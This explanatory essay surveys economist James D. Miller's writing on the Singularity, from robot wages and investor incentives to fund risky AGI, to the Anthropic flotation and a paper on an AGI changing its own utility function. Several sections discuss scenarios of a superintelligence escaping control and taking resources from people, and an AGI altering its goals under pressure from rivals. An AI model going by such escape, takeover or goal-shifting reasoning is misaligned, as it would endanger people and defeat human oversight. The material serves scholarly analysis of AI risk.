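# James D. Miller on the economics of the Singularity and AI risk

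## Singularity Rising (2012) and the ideas behind it

James D. Miller is an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts. Since 2003 he has written about what would happen to wages, investment and human survival if machines, or people, became far more intelligent than anyone alive today. His main book on the subject is *Singularity Rising* (2012). He uses ordinary economic tools, mostly price theory and game theory (the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide).

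Miller started in theoretical physics before turning to economics, according to Danaylov's interview *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (2013). His curriculum vitae lists a Stanford law degree (1992), a Chicago doctorate in economics (1997) and a post at Smith since 1996. His early papers cover perjury, the use of lotteries to settle lawsuits and, in work with D. Felton, game theory in Greek myth. He wrote a business book, *Game Theory at Work* (2003), and a microeconomics textbook (2008), and in 2004 he ran for the Massachusetts senate as a Republican and lost. He also spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit, a conference that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, and later started a podcast, *Future Strategist*. After the 2012 book, his focus shifted towards how a very intelligent machine would reason. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies,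 gave him $78,289 to write about utility functions, which assign a value to every outcome and so represent everything an agent cares about.

### The basic ideas

In Emerj's *A Wealthier, Healthier Society through Increased Automation?*, Miller described the Singularity as the period in which "an increase in human or machine intelligence radically changes civilization". He added that "maybe it brings utopia, maybe it destroys us". This loose definition sets no date and would cover a generation of much more intelligent children as well as an intelligent computer. Economists can restate it in terms of growth. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* compares the expected break to the agricultural and industrial revolutions and describes it as more dramatic than either.

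The machine version begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the whole range of human mental work. Because that work includes designing AI, an AGI could improve its own design, and the improved version could look for further improvements. A rapid series of such rounds, called an intelligence explosion, might turn an AI of about human level into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. People in this field disagree most about how quickly the rounds could follow one another.

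Another way to build a thinking machine is whole brain emulation, which means making a computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original does. The LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* splits the job into two largely independent parts. Engineers need a scan that records how the brain's 86 billion neurons connect, through some 170 trillion synapses, and a working model of how neurons respond to signals. The scan makes the emulation a copy of a particular person, but even a perfect scan is useless without the model. The approach is appealing because engineers would not have to discover how intelligence works, only how to copy it closely enough.

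### From robot columns to billion-dollar bots

Miller argued against worry in his first piece on the subject, "Robot Economics", which appeared in the online magazine Tech Central Station on 19 August 2003. Econlib (2003), an economics site, reprinted the central passage, in which Miller imagines an economy with two goods, wine and cake. If robots make so much cake that a bottle of wine buys a thousand cakes, people can make a good living from wine. If robots make huge amounts of wine, people should bake cakes instead. Miller concluded that at least one of the two trades must always pay.

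The reasoning relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a good should be made by the producer who gives up the least of other goods to make it, even if that producer is slower at everything. Suppose that in an hour a person can make one bottle of wine or two cakes, and a robot can make a hundred bottles or a thousand cakes. The robot is better at both, but it gives up ten cakes for every bottle it makes, while the person gives up only two. If a bottle trades for between two and ten cakes, the person does best to make wine and trade it for cake.

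Econlib readers challenged the argument's assumptions. Peter Gallagher objected that robots able to make as much wine and cake as they like give up nothing when they make more wine, so they have no reason to leave winemaking to anyone else. Later that day he largely withdrew the objection, reasoning that if a robot's hours are limited, cheap cake makes the human winemaker richer even when the robot wants nothing in return. Jason Ditz thought the whole argument ignored demand. He argued that people can consume only so much wine and cake, and that once robots have supplied all of both, the thing worth owning is raw material.

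Both objections have some force, but a plainer problem with the column is the wage. In the example, an hour of human work can never be worth more than a hundredth of an hour of robot work. If a robot rents for five dollars an hour, a person earns at most five cents an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that people will have something worth making, but their pay may be too low to live on.

Miller seems to have seen this early. In March 2004 Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks, took issue on his blog with a U.S. News article that quoted a "Miller", very likely the same economist. Robotic Nation's *Robots in the factory* (2004) reproduces Miller's argument that displaced workers' wages would fall until replacing them no longer saved money. Automation might lower pay, he said, but "it shouldn't ever leave them unemployable". Brain answered with the article's own example, a manufacturer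 that had bought four used robots for $40,000. He argued that no wage cut could let a person compete, because robots work around the clock, need no health insurance and get cheaper every year. The manufacturer had not dismissed anyone, but it had increased output without hiring more staff. Both men expected wages to fall. They disagreed about whether wages would stop falling at a level a person could accept, which depends on how cheap robots become and can't be settled by a theorem about trade.

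Miller returned to the theme in an October 2004 column on whether to fear "cosmetic neurology", the use of brain drugs by healthy people, and again in "The Singular Sensation", published on 15 August 2005. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve itself very fast, or "foom". Miller contributed a guest post, "Billion Dollar Bots", on 22 November. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

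The post starts from the premise that better software reduces the amount of hardware an emulation, or "bot", needs, and vice versa. A rich enough backer can therefore get the first bot early, while the software is still crude, by paying for enormous amounts of computing. Miller expected backers to do this even at a heavy loss, because the first builder would win "a guaranteed place in the history books".

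He then worked out how far the money would go. A group with $300 million should rent machines at off-peak hours rather than buy a computer. If a thousand hours are enough to prove that the bot works, $300 million would rent roughly $3 billion of hardware. (The ratio is about right for an owner who wants the machines to pay for themselves in a year, since a thousand hours is a little over a ninth of a year.) The bot might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, so the backers would get the equivalent of about a hundred hours of human thought.

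This is absurd as a business, but the bot would prove that such a machine can be built, and Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, would then bring down the price. If the cost halves every two years, $3 billion of hardware costs about $3,000 after forty years. People would see that cheap bots were coming within their lifetimes, and Miller thought this expectation would "radically change the world" years before the bots themselves did. Much of his later economics, including his work on saving and on investors in AGI, builds on that remark.

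Governments would expect the same. Miller suspected that they would put trillions into "bot Manhattan Projects", and that the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone go slowly enough to make the bots safe. But whatever the other did, each would improve its chance of winning by taking risks with safety, so both would hurry. Miller hoped for an American lead so large that China would not try and the United States could wait. Given China's growth rate, he doubted that this would happen.

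Hanson replied that Miller was assuming people would believe they were in a total war, and that there need not be a race to win. Miller responded by asking what John von Neumann would have done. Von Neumann, one of the best mathematicians of the century and a founder of game theory, had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

The dilemma only works if coming second is very bad, and the exchange shows that this is the weak point in the argument. If the runner-up can buy or copy bots a year later, racing gains little and is just as dangerous. Von Neumann's example suggests that very intelligent advisers can believe coming second would be a disaster and press for war because of it, though it doesn't show that they would be right. A government that took such advice would race whether or not there was anything to win.

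Miller was calmer about markets than Carl Shulman, the debate's other guest. Shulman argued that the first project with cost-effective emulations would earn a far higher return on its research spending than any rival. Miller pointed out that a rival with good long-run prospects could raise all the money it wanted, so the leader would have no financial advantage. Shulman replied that lenders rely on courts to make debtors pay, and that a firm that had completed an intelligence explosion would be beyond the reach of any court. Shulman's reply seems right, and it limits Miller's point to the period before anyone gets far ahead.

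### The argument of the book

*Singularity Rising* came out on 16 October 2012. It starts from the premise that brains are "essentially organic computers", a phrase from a summary of an interview with Miller on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. If they are, a brain's worth of computation should eventually become cheap as the price of computation falls. This argument about hardware doesn't establish who will write the software or give a firm date, though Miller did call the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045 "robust".

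The Singularity could come from an AI that improves itself or from engineers emulating brains. Failing both, people might become more intelligent through embryo selection and genetic change, or through drugs and training. Miller held that natural selection had already been raising human intelligence over the past few thousand years, and he speculated about what deliberate enhancement might do over the next forty years. The half of the book on human enhancement makes his case stronger than most writing on the Singularity, because his case doesn't depend on AI succeeding.

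More intelligence should mean more growth because economic output ultimately comes from human brains. In one of the book's scenarios, drugs meant for Alzheimer's patients, or for soldiers who must stay alert, turn out to raise the IQ of everyone who takes them and add a percentage point to annual worldwide growth. Over the forty years Miller considered, this would make the world economy nearly 50% larger than it would otherwise have been.

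Who gets the money depends heavily on the route to the Singularity. In one scenario, billions of cheap AIs compete with people, drive human wages "to almost nothing" and make investors rich. This is the wine and cake example with the price of robots falling rapidly. Anyone who can copy a worker at will keeps making copies until the work pays no more than the cost of the computer that does it, and people who offer the same work have to accept the same pay. In another scenario, inequality drops worldwide because new technologies make up for what growing up in poverty does to the mind. Miller's 2003 claim that people will always have something profitable to do is consistent with both scenarios, but it is less reassuring when that work could pay almost nothing.

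His answer was partly to question whether people need jobs. Danaylov cited Miller's idea of "honorable unemployment" as one reason he found Miller's vision of the future richer and in some ways more utopian than Hanson's. Similarly, Miller told Emerj that the "key mistake" is to suppose that people are worse off without work. He thought a society in which people could choose whether to work would be a great outcome.

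In the same interview he doubted that the end of work was near. Robots that do manual jobs more cheaply leave consumers with money to spend on other things, and that spending creates jobs. He compared the worry about lost jobs to the broken window fallacy, the mistake of thinking a smashed window helps trade because the glazier gets work. The owner who pays the glazier may give up a dinner out, so the restaurant loses what the glazier gains. This is a sound reply to the fear that automation destroys spending, but the new spending creates human jobs only if people can still do some things more cheaply than machines, and the scenario of billions of cheap AIs takes most of those away.

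Miller also considered the possibility that AI would kill everyone. The AI he feared most would be indifferent to people rather than hostile. Nearly any large goal takes energy and matter, which people also use, and a superintelligence with no reason to leave them any would take what it needed. This worry came from Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Miller added an economic explanation of why the profit motive would not lead firms to prevent the danger. Preventing the destruction of the world is a public good, because everyone benefits no matter who pays. A firm that spends a billion dollars on caution bears the full cost but receives only a tiny part of the benefit, so firms will spend too little.

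Governments face the prisoner's dilemma instead. In the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun Billion Dollar Bots*, one reader of the book picked out Miller's point that belief in a Singularity could itself be an existential risk. A nuclear power that thought a hostile country was about to finish a self-improving AI might attack to stop it, even if it was mistaken about the AI.

Miller was undecided on policy, which follows from his definition. People who expect a good Singularity should want faster investment, such as through lower business taxes. People who expect a bad one should want to slow down, but he told Emerj that if the United States stopped developing faster chips, a country such as China would develop them instead. He settled on putting more money into AI safety.

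The book also offers readers Miller's "practical career and investment advice". Some of it can be inferred from the scenarios. If wages may collapse while investors grow rich, it is better to own part of the machines than to depend on a salary. Until then, skill pays, since the advantage of being very smart has kept rising over the past fifty years, as Miller told Emerj. In later work he returned to the harder question of how much the prospect of a Singularity should change saving and schooling.

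### Critics, and what has happened since

Most of the endorsements came from people already involved in the subject, including Thiel and the head of the Singularity Institute. Another was the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had written an early essay on the Singularity and promised "things in this book that could mess with your head". Peter Rothman of *H+ Magazine* was less enthusiastic. His *Editor’s Blog Review* recommended the book as a "concise, cogent, and relatively painless" introduction that he might prefer to Kurzweil for many beginners, but warned that readers who knew Yudkowsky's circle would find no surprises.

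The most useful review is Hanson's *Miller's Singularity Rising*, based on an advance copy. Hanson first complains that Miller never says which path he thinks is likely or when, although he advises readers as if something will happen in their lifetimes. Hanson also finds it odd that Miller discusses emulations only as a large economy of many competing minds, and other AI only as a single "ultra AI". Miller doesn't consider a lone super-emulation or an economy of many AIs, and he doesn't explain the choice. This matters a lot because almost all of the book's economic analysis assumes many competing minds, while the catastrophe it describes depends on a single mind.

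Hanson also rejected the book's timetable, in which a human-level AI turns itself into an ultra AI within "weeks, days, or even hours". Miller gave three reasons for expecting such speed. First, self-reproducing nanotechnology factories might double every hour. Second, a chimpanzee is not far below von Neumann on a scale of all possible minds, so a small further step might make an AI much more capable. Third, an AI could use materials and structures that evolution could not reach. Hanson did not see how these reasons imply that one AI could outgrow the rest of the world combined within weeks, and his argument is the stronger one. The second and third are reasons to think that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, but they don't establish how quickly. Only the first includes a rate, and it depends on factories that the AI would first have to invent.

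Miller set out Hanson's case in the book itself. It compares a lone AI to a James Bond villain who develops super-weapons on a private island with a handful of followers, which is silly because a few henchmen cannot out-invent all the world's weapons laboratories. The AI has to win a race against everyone else and, for an explosion, it has to finish "before humanity completes its next stride". Miller thought that a sufficiently smart AI could do this and that one only slightly brighter than von Neumann would have no chance. Hanson agreed on both points, but the book does not explain how an AI would get from the lower level to the higher one before its competitors do.

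Hanson had made the same argument from history in the 2008 debate. Douglas Engelbart's team built tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed the public the first computer mouse, working hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson could hardly imagine a better start for a runaway team. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

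Readers of the review at Overcoming Bias gave very different numerical answers to the question. One calculated that an AI which doubled its intelligence every six months would be about a thousand times more intelligent after five years. Another answered that a single human-level AI is one more worker in a world of ten billion, a speed-up of 0.00000001 percent. Neither asked how many copies of the AI there would be. That number matters because a hundred million copies might change everything even if one changes nothing, and it depends on what a copy costs to run. By Miller's own 2008 figures, the first would cost billions and think at a tenth of human speed. Those figures suggest years of warning, at least for emulations, which fits poorly with the weeks or hours given in 2012.

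AI has since advanced much further than the book's other routes, and in a form that Hanson found missing from the book. As of 2026, several companies sell rival systems of broadly similar strength, and each system runs in a great many copies at once. Miller reserved this kind of competition among many AIs for emulations, but it has arrived without them. One of these systems could still pull far ahead of the others later.

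Brain emulation has progressed slowly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping one mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run in parallel for about five years. The imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading of the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. At the same price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost between $9 trillion and $26 trillion, not including the computer needed to run the emulation. Miller expected the billions to be spent on hardware, but so far the obstacle is proofreading. AI might take over that work, in which case emulation would come after advanced AI and because of it.

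In embryo selection, parents have several embryos tested and implant the one with the best genetic score. To estimate the gain in IQ, suppose that the score accounts for 5 percent of the variation in IQ and works as well between siblings as between strangers, which is a generous assumption. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the part the score predicts has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. Among siblings the spread is smaller by a factor of √2, which leaves 2.4 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of just under 4 points. A hundred embryos would raise the gain only to about 6. Larger gains need more predictive scores, and the children would in any case take two decades to reach the labour market, so embryo selection could hardly transform an economy by 2045. The drugs have done even less, and the extra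 percentage point of world growth has not appeared.

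## How a possible Singularity distorts investment, saving and schooling, 2012 to 2023

These technologies can affect the economy even if they never work, because people act on what they expect. Miller made this point about emulations in 2008, and four years later he applied it to investors in AGI. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, he asked how a firm would behave if its product might make its investors very rich or make money worthless. He wrote the chapter for Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of academic essays, and Robin Hanson added a short reply. Miller said that he had used only basic microeconomics and had not looked for worst cases, but he called many of the resulting predictions "horrific".

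### A firm with three possible outcomes

In the model, a firm's attempt to build an AGI has one of three outcomes. In Unsuccessful, the firm builds no AGI and its investors lose out. In Riches, it builds an AGI that does extremely profitable work, such as writing software or developing drugs, and money still has value. In Foom, the AGI goes through an intelligence explosion and money loses its value. This could be because everyone is dead, because nothing is scarce any more, or because whoever holds power afterwards shares out wealth without regard to who owned what.

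Miller assumed that investors are self-interested and "small", meaning that no single investor can change the firm's fate or its share price. By this standard Bill Gates would be a small investor in IBM even if he owned $100 million of its stock. If the business is worth $20 a share and Gates's purchase pushes the price above that, someone else will sell until it returns to $20.

Suppose a small investor is choosing between the firm's shares and a government bond. The shares do better in Riches and the bond does better if the firm is Unsuccessful. In Foom both are worth nothing, so the choice makes no difference. The investor should therefore ignore Foom and ask how the shares do in the cases where money survives:

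Expected payoff per dollar = P(Riches) × payoff ÷ (P(Riches) + P(Unsuccessful))

In an invented example of the formula, success pays $8 for every dollar invested. Plan A has a 10 percent chance of Riches and a 90 percent chance of being Unsuccessful, so its expected payoff is 80 cents and nobody invests. Plan B has the same 10 percent chance of Riches, but a 10 percent chance of being Unsuccessful and an 80 percent chance of Foom. Its expected payoff is 0.1 × 8 ÷ 0.2, or $4, so investors fund it. Plan B is no more likely to succeed, and it attracts money only because most of plan A's failures have been replaced by cases where no other investment would have done better.

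Miller's own numbers are more extreme. On one path the firm has a 50 percent chance of Riches, a 50 percent chance of failure and no chance of Foom. On the other it has a 1 percent chance of Riches, a 1 percent chance of failure and a 98 percent chance of Foom. Investors should be equally willing to fund either path, because on both the shares return more than the bond in half of the outcomes where money survives.

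The kind of Foom doesn't matter to investors either. Miller compared two paths with identical odds, one leading to a utopian Foom and the other to a Foom that kills everyone. An investor's few dollars don't affect which one happens, so if the deadly path is slightly cheaper, the firm can more easily raise money for it.

This way of thinking could even lead a firm to reject a safer design. Miller imagined that programmers already had a "friendly AGI framework", a set of protocols that made any Foom very likely to turn out well. A firm that has built an AGI may be able to choose between controlling it, which brings Riches, and letting it improve itself, which brings Foom. Investors gain from their shares only in Riches, so the firm has to promise them that it will choose Riches. If the firm has used the framework, investors can't believe the promise, because everyone involved, including them,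 would rather live in a utopia than collect dividends. If the firm has made its software incompatible with the framework, investors can believe the promise, because letting the AGI improve itself would be suicide. But any Foom that the firm then causes by accident is more likely to be deadly.

This is the most ingenious step in the chapter and also the most fragile, because it needs a framework so reliable that the firm would set off an intelligence explosion on purpose. A framework that only made disasters somewhat less likely would tempt nobody to do that, so it wouldn't undermine the promise. Miller made a similar point in a footnote, accepting that a firm might adopt the framework if it reduced the chance of failure without guaranteeing a utopia.

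### The mithril mine

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed Miller in July 2013 for *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*. Miller compared the investor to someone betting on whether a huge asteroid will hit the Earth. That person should bet everything they own that it will miss, because if they lose the bet they won't be around to pay. Muehlhauser objected that nobody can stop an asteroid by refusing to bet, whereas investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project and urge others to refuse too.

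Miller answered with a story borrowing from Tolkien. A mine probably contains mithril, an extremely valuable metal, but digging might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilization. An investor who fears the Balrog can turn the miner away, but the miner will probably raise the money elsewhere, perhaps from people who don't believe in Balrogs. Even if this mine closes, someone else will eventually dig there, if only because mithril has military value. The investor faces the danger either way and may as well have a share of the profits. A self-interested investor cares how much the investment itself changes the probability of destruction, and for most investors the change is close to zero.

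That is right for someone who cares only about themselves, but much less convincing for anyone who cares about other people. Suppose ten thousand equal investors together create a 10 percent chance of human extinction. Each investor adds one chance in a hundred thousand, which is a trivial risk to their own life but amounts to 82,000 expected deaths across a population of 8.2 billion. For an altruist, the case for investing therefore depends entirely on the claim that someone else would provide the money.

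Miller had considered a related objection in the chapter, that even a tiny influence over a utopian Foom might sway an investor because such a Foom would bring billions of years of bliss. He replied that people who believe in the Singularity don't behave like this. Many of them think donations to the Singularity Institute raise the chance of a good outcome, yet they (Miller included himself) still spend money on vacations, candy and video games. This is fair evidence for the model, which depends only on how people act.

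The three-outcome model depends on investors taking Foom seriously, though, while the story of the mine works best if many investors don't believe in Balrogs. Someone who thinks Foom is a fantasy will probably count plan B's 80 percent as ordinary failure, expect to get back 80 cents on the dollar and decide not to invest.

On 13 February 2017 Miller, who posts on the forum LessWrong as James_Miller, turned the story into a dialogue called "Allegory On AI Risk, Game Theory, and Mithril". The choice is now whether to work for the mine rather than whether to invest in it. Thorin, the owner, offers a job to Bifur, who fears the Balrog. Thorin argues that one more miner is very unlikely to wake it, and that kings who need mithril for their armies will never ban mining. He says rich dwarves won't stop the mining either, since they made their fortunes from mithril and have just started an open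 initiative to spread better mining methods. This is presumably a dig at OpenAI, then fourteen months old. Bifur says that refusing the job would at least cause a delay. Thorin replies that if Bifur mines gold instead, the gold company will hire one dwarf fewer, and that dwarf can mine mithril. He says Bifur would do better to take the salary and spend some of it on a wizard who is working on a spell to control Balrogs.

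The post drew 57 comments. One reader thought the allegory suited fossil fuels better than AI. Another complained that a story written to reach a particular conclusion proves nothing. Miller replied that he was a teacher and had written it to communicate his beliefs about AI, and he confirmed that he agreed with Thorin. The most useful comment argued that, since nobody knows where the Balrog is, each blow of the pick carries its own risk of reaching it, rather than being a small step towards a known depth. The commenter expected some dwarves who saw it this way to decide not to mine.

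Thorin's point about gold is sound if plenty of miners are as skilled as Bifur and don't mind the risk. It fails when the skill is rare, as it may be among leading AI researchers. The company then has to raise pay to replace Bifur, so it hires fewer people. If supply and demand respond equally strongly to pay, each refusal reduces the workforce by half a worker. The same reasoning applies to a backer whose money would be hard to replace.

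### Hanson's reply and the problem of rivals

Hanson accepted the logic of the chapter but not its assumptions, which he thought "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller had imagined a single firm that develops a whole AGI at once and then remakes the world before anyone can react. Hanson told Muehlhauser that he instead expected an industry in which each firm makes a small part, competes with several others to make it, and improves it a little at a time.

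Miller conceded in the interview that his analysis "does become worthless" for anyone who sufficiently discounts the possibility of a Foom. He also agreed that the history of technology supports Hanson, because an intelligence explosion would break sharply with all of it. He still saw a significant chance of such an explosion, largely because of Yudkowsky's arguments. Muehlhauser added that it matters which history one consults, since Yudkowsky had argued that the evolution of human brains supports the opposite view.

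The analysis quickly loses its value as the chance of Foom falls. If Foom takes the place of failure and the chance of Riches stays the same, the expected payoff rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − P(Foom)). An 80 percent chance of Foom multiplies the expected payoff by five, but a 10 percent chance raises it by only 11 percent and a 1 percent chance by about 1 percent.

The result can also go the other way. An AGI that gets out of control may well be one that would otherwise have made its owners rich, in which case Foom replaces Riches. Moving five percentage points from Riches to Foom in plan A cuts the expected payoff from 80 cents to 42, which gives investors good reason to dislike that risk. Miller's result therefore depends on which outcome the extra risk of Foom replaces, as well as on its size.

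Hanson's other objection, in his reply to Miller, was that a private firm was more likely than a public one to attempt an ambitious, risky AI project. Private firms made 54.5 percent of American business investment, excluding housing, in 2007, and appeared 3.5 times more responsive to new opportunities than public ones. In 83.2 percent of private firms, the manager is a controlling shareholder, who would consider what happens if money loses its value.

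Miller explained why shareholders might prefer plan B, but his model doesn't explain why the people who run the firm would choose it. They would die with everyone else, and their decisions do affect the odds.

Miller's best answer is competition, which he illustrated in the chapter with another fantasy. The owner of a magic book can summon a genie and must choose how powerful to make it. A genie with too little power is useless, and one with too much escapes and destroys mankind, but nobody knows the safe limit. The owner then learns that other people are summoning genies at the same moment. If the limit is low, one of the other genies will probably destroy the world anyway. The owner's choice matters only if the world survives those genies, which is more likely when the limit is high, so the owner should choose more power than before. Everyone else reasons the same way and also chooses more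 power, which makes a low limit even more dangerous and gives them all a further reason to increase it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a low limit and a high one are equally likely, and that rivals have a four in five chance of ending the world if the limit is low and no chance if it is high. Among the cases in which the world survives the rivals, the high limit is five times as likely as the low one. A careful owner should therefore act as if the odds were five to one in favor of the high limit.

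Miller noted that the effect disappears if all the genies would escape together or not at all. It becomes ambiguous if gold loses value as more genies produce it, because a smaller prize is less worth dying for. In a military contest, where the loser suffers greatly, the effect returns in full. He doubted that governments could solve the problem, since countries that could not agree to limit greenhouse gases were unlikely to agree on AI, and small groups could work in secret. He put more hope in charities that might make safe designs cheaper.

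### The Anthropic flotation

On 19 November 2026 small investors could buy shares in Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest flotation on record, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that up to 20 percent of the offering was for retail investors. The comparison with Miller's model is this reference's own.

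Anthropic disclosed the risk of Foom in its S-1 filing. Two months earlier, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had made fun of the lawyers who would have to list the collapse of civilization among the risks to shareholders, and the real filing came close to that. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that it contains a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Nolan added that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

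Investors bought anyway. Anthropic had first suggested a price of $70 to $78 and was able to charge more despite fears about AI, according to the Associated Press report in KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*. Miller's model predicts this, but so do simpler explanations. An investor who ignores the cases where money is worthless will pay the same price as one who thinks the warning is only legal caution. If Amodei's range is the chance of Foom, and that chance comes entirely out of the chance of failure, the shares should look 11 to 33 percent better than they otherwise would. That would be hard to detect in a stock that opened at $111.50 and fell 13 percent by the close. News that made extinction more likely without changing expected profits or regulation would be a better test, because the price should not fall if Miller is right.

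The flotation offers little support for Miller's prediction that firms will avoid safe designs to please investors. Amodei told the press he wanted to show that a company could make the right choices on safety and still be very successful. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, pointed out that Anthropic also acknowledged its models might advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. This looks more like the ordinary underspending on caution that Miller described in *Singularity Rising* than the chapter's special case, which depends on money losing its value. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly complained that the document has little about the risks to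 people other than investors.

The comparison favors Hanson. Several firms compete, and so far they have improved their products step by step. Private investors also paid for the early, risky work. Mowshowitz put the amount Anthropic had raised before the flotation at $141 billion. The founders keep control through a special class of share, and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported that Anthropic warned in its filing that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. So even as a public company, Anthropic has the kind of controlling owners who Hanson thought would take the end of money into account.

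Those owners are going ahead anyway, and Miller's argument about rivals explains this better than his argument about investors does. Mowshowitz writes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Owners who believe that someone else will dig the mine have much the same reason to dig as a small investor has to buy shares. If the plan works quickly enough, it could also cause the sudden change that Hanson thought so unlikely.

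### Spending now and learning less

The 2012 model is about where savers put their money, but a likely Foom also weakens the reason to save at all. Because Foom makes shares and bonds equally worthless, it doesn't affect an investor's choice between them, but it does make spending the money on a holiday this year more attractive relative to either.

If the firm will go ahead with plan B whatever one investor does, a dollar of its shares returns an average of 80 cents that can still buy something, across all the cases including Foom. A dollar in a bond that pays no interest returns 20 cents on the same basis. The shares are a much better investment than the bond, but spending the dollar now may be better than either. People who believed these odds would put whatever they saved into the firm but would save very little, so it might still struggle to raise money.

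Smaller risks also matter over a working life. If people expect a 2 percent chance each year that money will lose all its value, there is about a 45 percent chance that savings will be worthless within thirty years. Lenders would want roughly two extra percentage points of interest a year to make up for the risk.

Miller had already linked expectations to interest rates in a 2016 Business Insider column, *Genetically enhancing our children could raise interest rates*. He asked readers to imagine that in 2021 fertility clinics produced babies who would grow up with 15 more IQ points than otherwise, and that experts expected a further 50 points within ten years. The children would take decades to affect output, but Miller argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise at once because people would borrow more and save less. Governments would borrow more because they expected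 a richer tax base, and firms would borrow more because equipment and buildings are worth more when workers are more skilled. Many people would save less for retirement because they would no longer fear for Social Security.

The reasoning is standard and, unlike the Foom model, doesn't assume that money will lose its value. Two guests on Miller's podcast told him that large gains might be possible within five to ten years, but ten years later the clinics' embryo selection still offers only a few points. The column's prediction therefore remains untested.

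Miller (2023), in *Expecting the Future*, applied the same approach to AI. People may save less because they expect either extreme wealth or catastrophe, and politicians may borrow more because they expect a boom. Miller also discussed how AI's military value and the advantages of developing it on a large scale could bring the United States and China into conflict.

The prediction that people will save less is less certain than it looks, because one scenario in *Singularity Rising* gives them a reason to save more. If AIs drive wages to almost nothing and make investors rich, people who expect to live on their savings should save as much as they can now. Saving falls only if people think this outcome is less likely than one in which savings are useless or unnecessary. Someone who can't tell which is coming might sensibly save more, since being poor among rich investors is much worse than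 dying with unspent savings.

Miller's argument about schooling is stronger because it doesn't depend on what happens to money. He suggested that young people may invest less in education if they expect AI to make their skills obsolete before middle age. Suppose a degree costs $100,000 in fees and lost pay and raises earnings by $10,000 a year. At 3 percent interest, forty years of higher earnings are worth about $231,000 today, so the degree is a good investment. If the skill loses its value after ten years, the higher earnings are worth only about $85,000, and the student would have done better to start work. The problem is worst for long courses such as medicine, because students spend more years studying while human work still pays.

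Interest rates have recently moved in the direction that Miller expected. The Associated Press reported in KSL that heavy spending by AI companies had scared lenders and helped to push borrowing rates up. Anthropic alone has signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years. The rise in rates partly matches the 2016 argument that firms borrow to prepare for a richer future, but lenders also charge an AI company more when they fear it will go bankrupt. Interest on safe government bonds would be a better guide because it includes little allowance for default, though it would rise whether people expected an economic boom or an AI intelligence explosion. College enrolment would be just as hard to interpret, because a shortage of junior jobs today could discourage students as much as the fear of being obsolete at forty.

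## Bargaining among superintelligences and the case for doom, 2018 to 2024

Miller's investor model stops when money loses its value, and takes whatever the AI does next as given. His later papers are about how a very capable AI would deal with other agents. The 2018 grant for work on utility functions helped pay for the main one, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), which Miller wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the mathematician Olle Häggström. They argued that an AGI among powerful rivals might choose to change what it cares about.

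This goes against two standard ideas. One is philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The other is that an AGI will protect the goal it has. A paperclip maximizer will decide against switching to thumbtacks because the switch would result in fewer paperclips. Häggström (2020), announcing the paper on his blog, wrote that both ideas need careful scrutiny once an AGI has to interact with other agents.

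The paper distinguishes two versions of Bostrom's thesis and argues against only the strong one, which holds that in any environment, nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence. The weak version holds only that for nearly any such pair, there is some environment where the two can be combined.

### Why an AGI might change its goals

An AGI should change its utility function only if it expects the change to leave it better off as judged by its current utility function. The authors thought a change would usually meet this condition only if the AGI cared how other agents treated it and those agents could see at least part of its utility function.

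One of the journal's referees found the idea contradictory, according to the published reviews of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. The referee asked why an AGI that could produce more paperclips by behaving differently wouldn't just do so and keep its goal. The authors answered with the example of a villain who has a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. The villain will destroy everything the victim values unless the victim's utility function changes, so changing only behavior won't work. The referee accepted the example but doubted that it could support a general claim.

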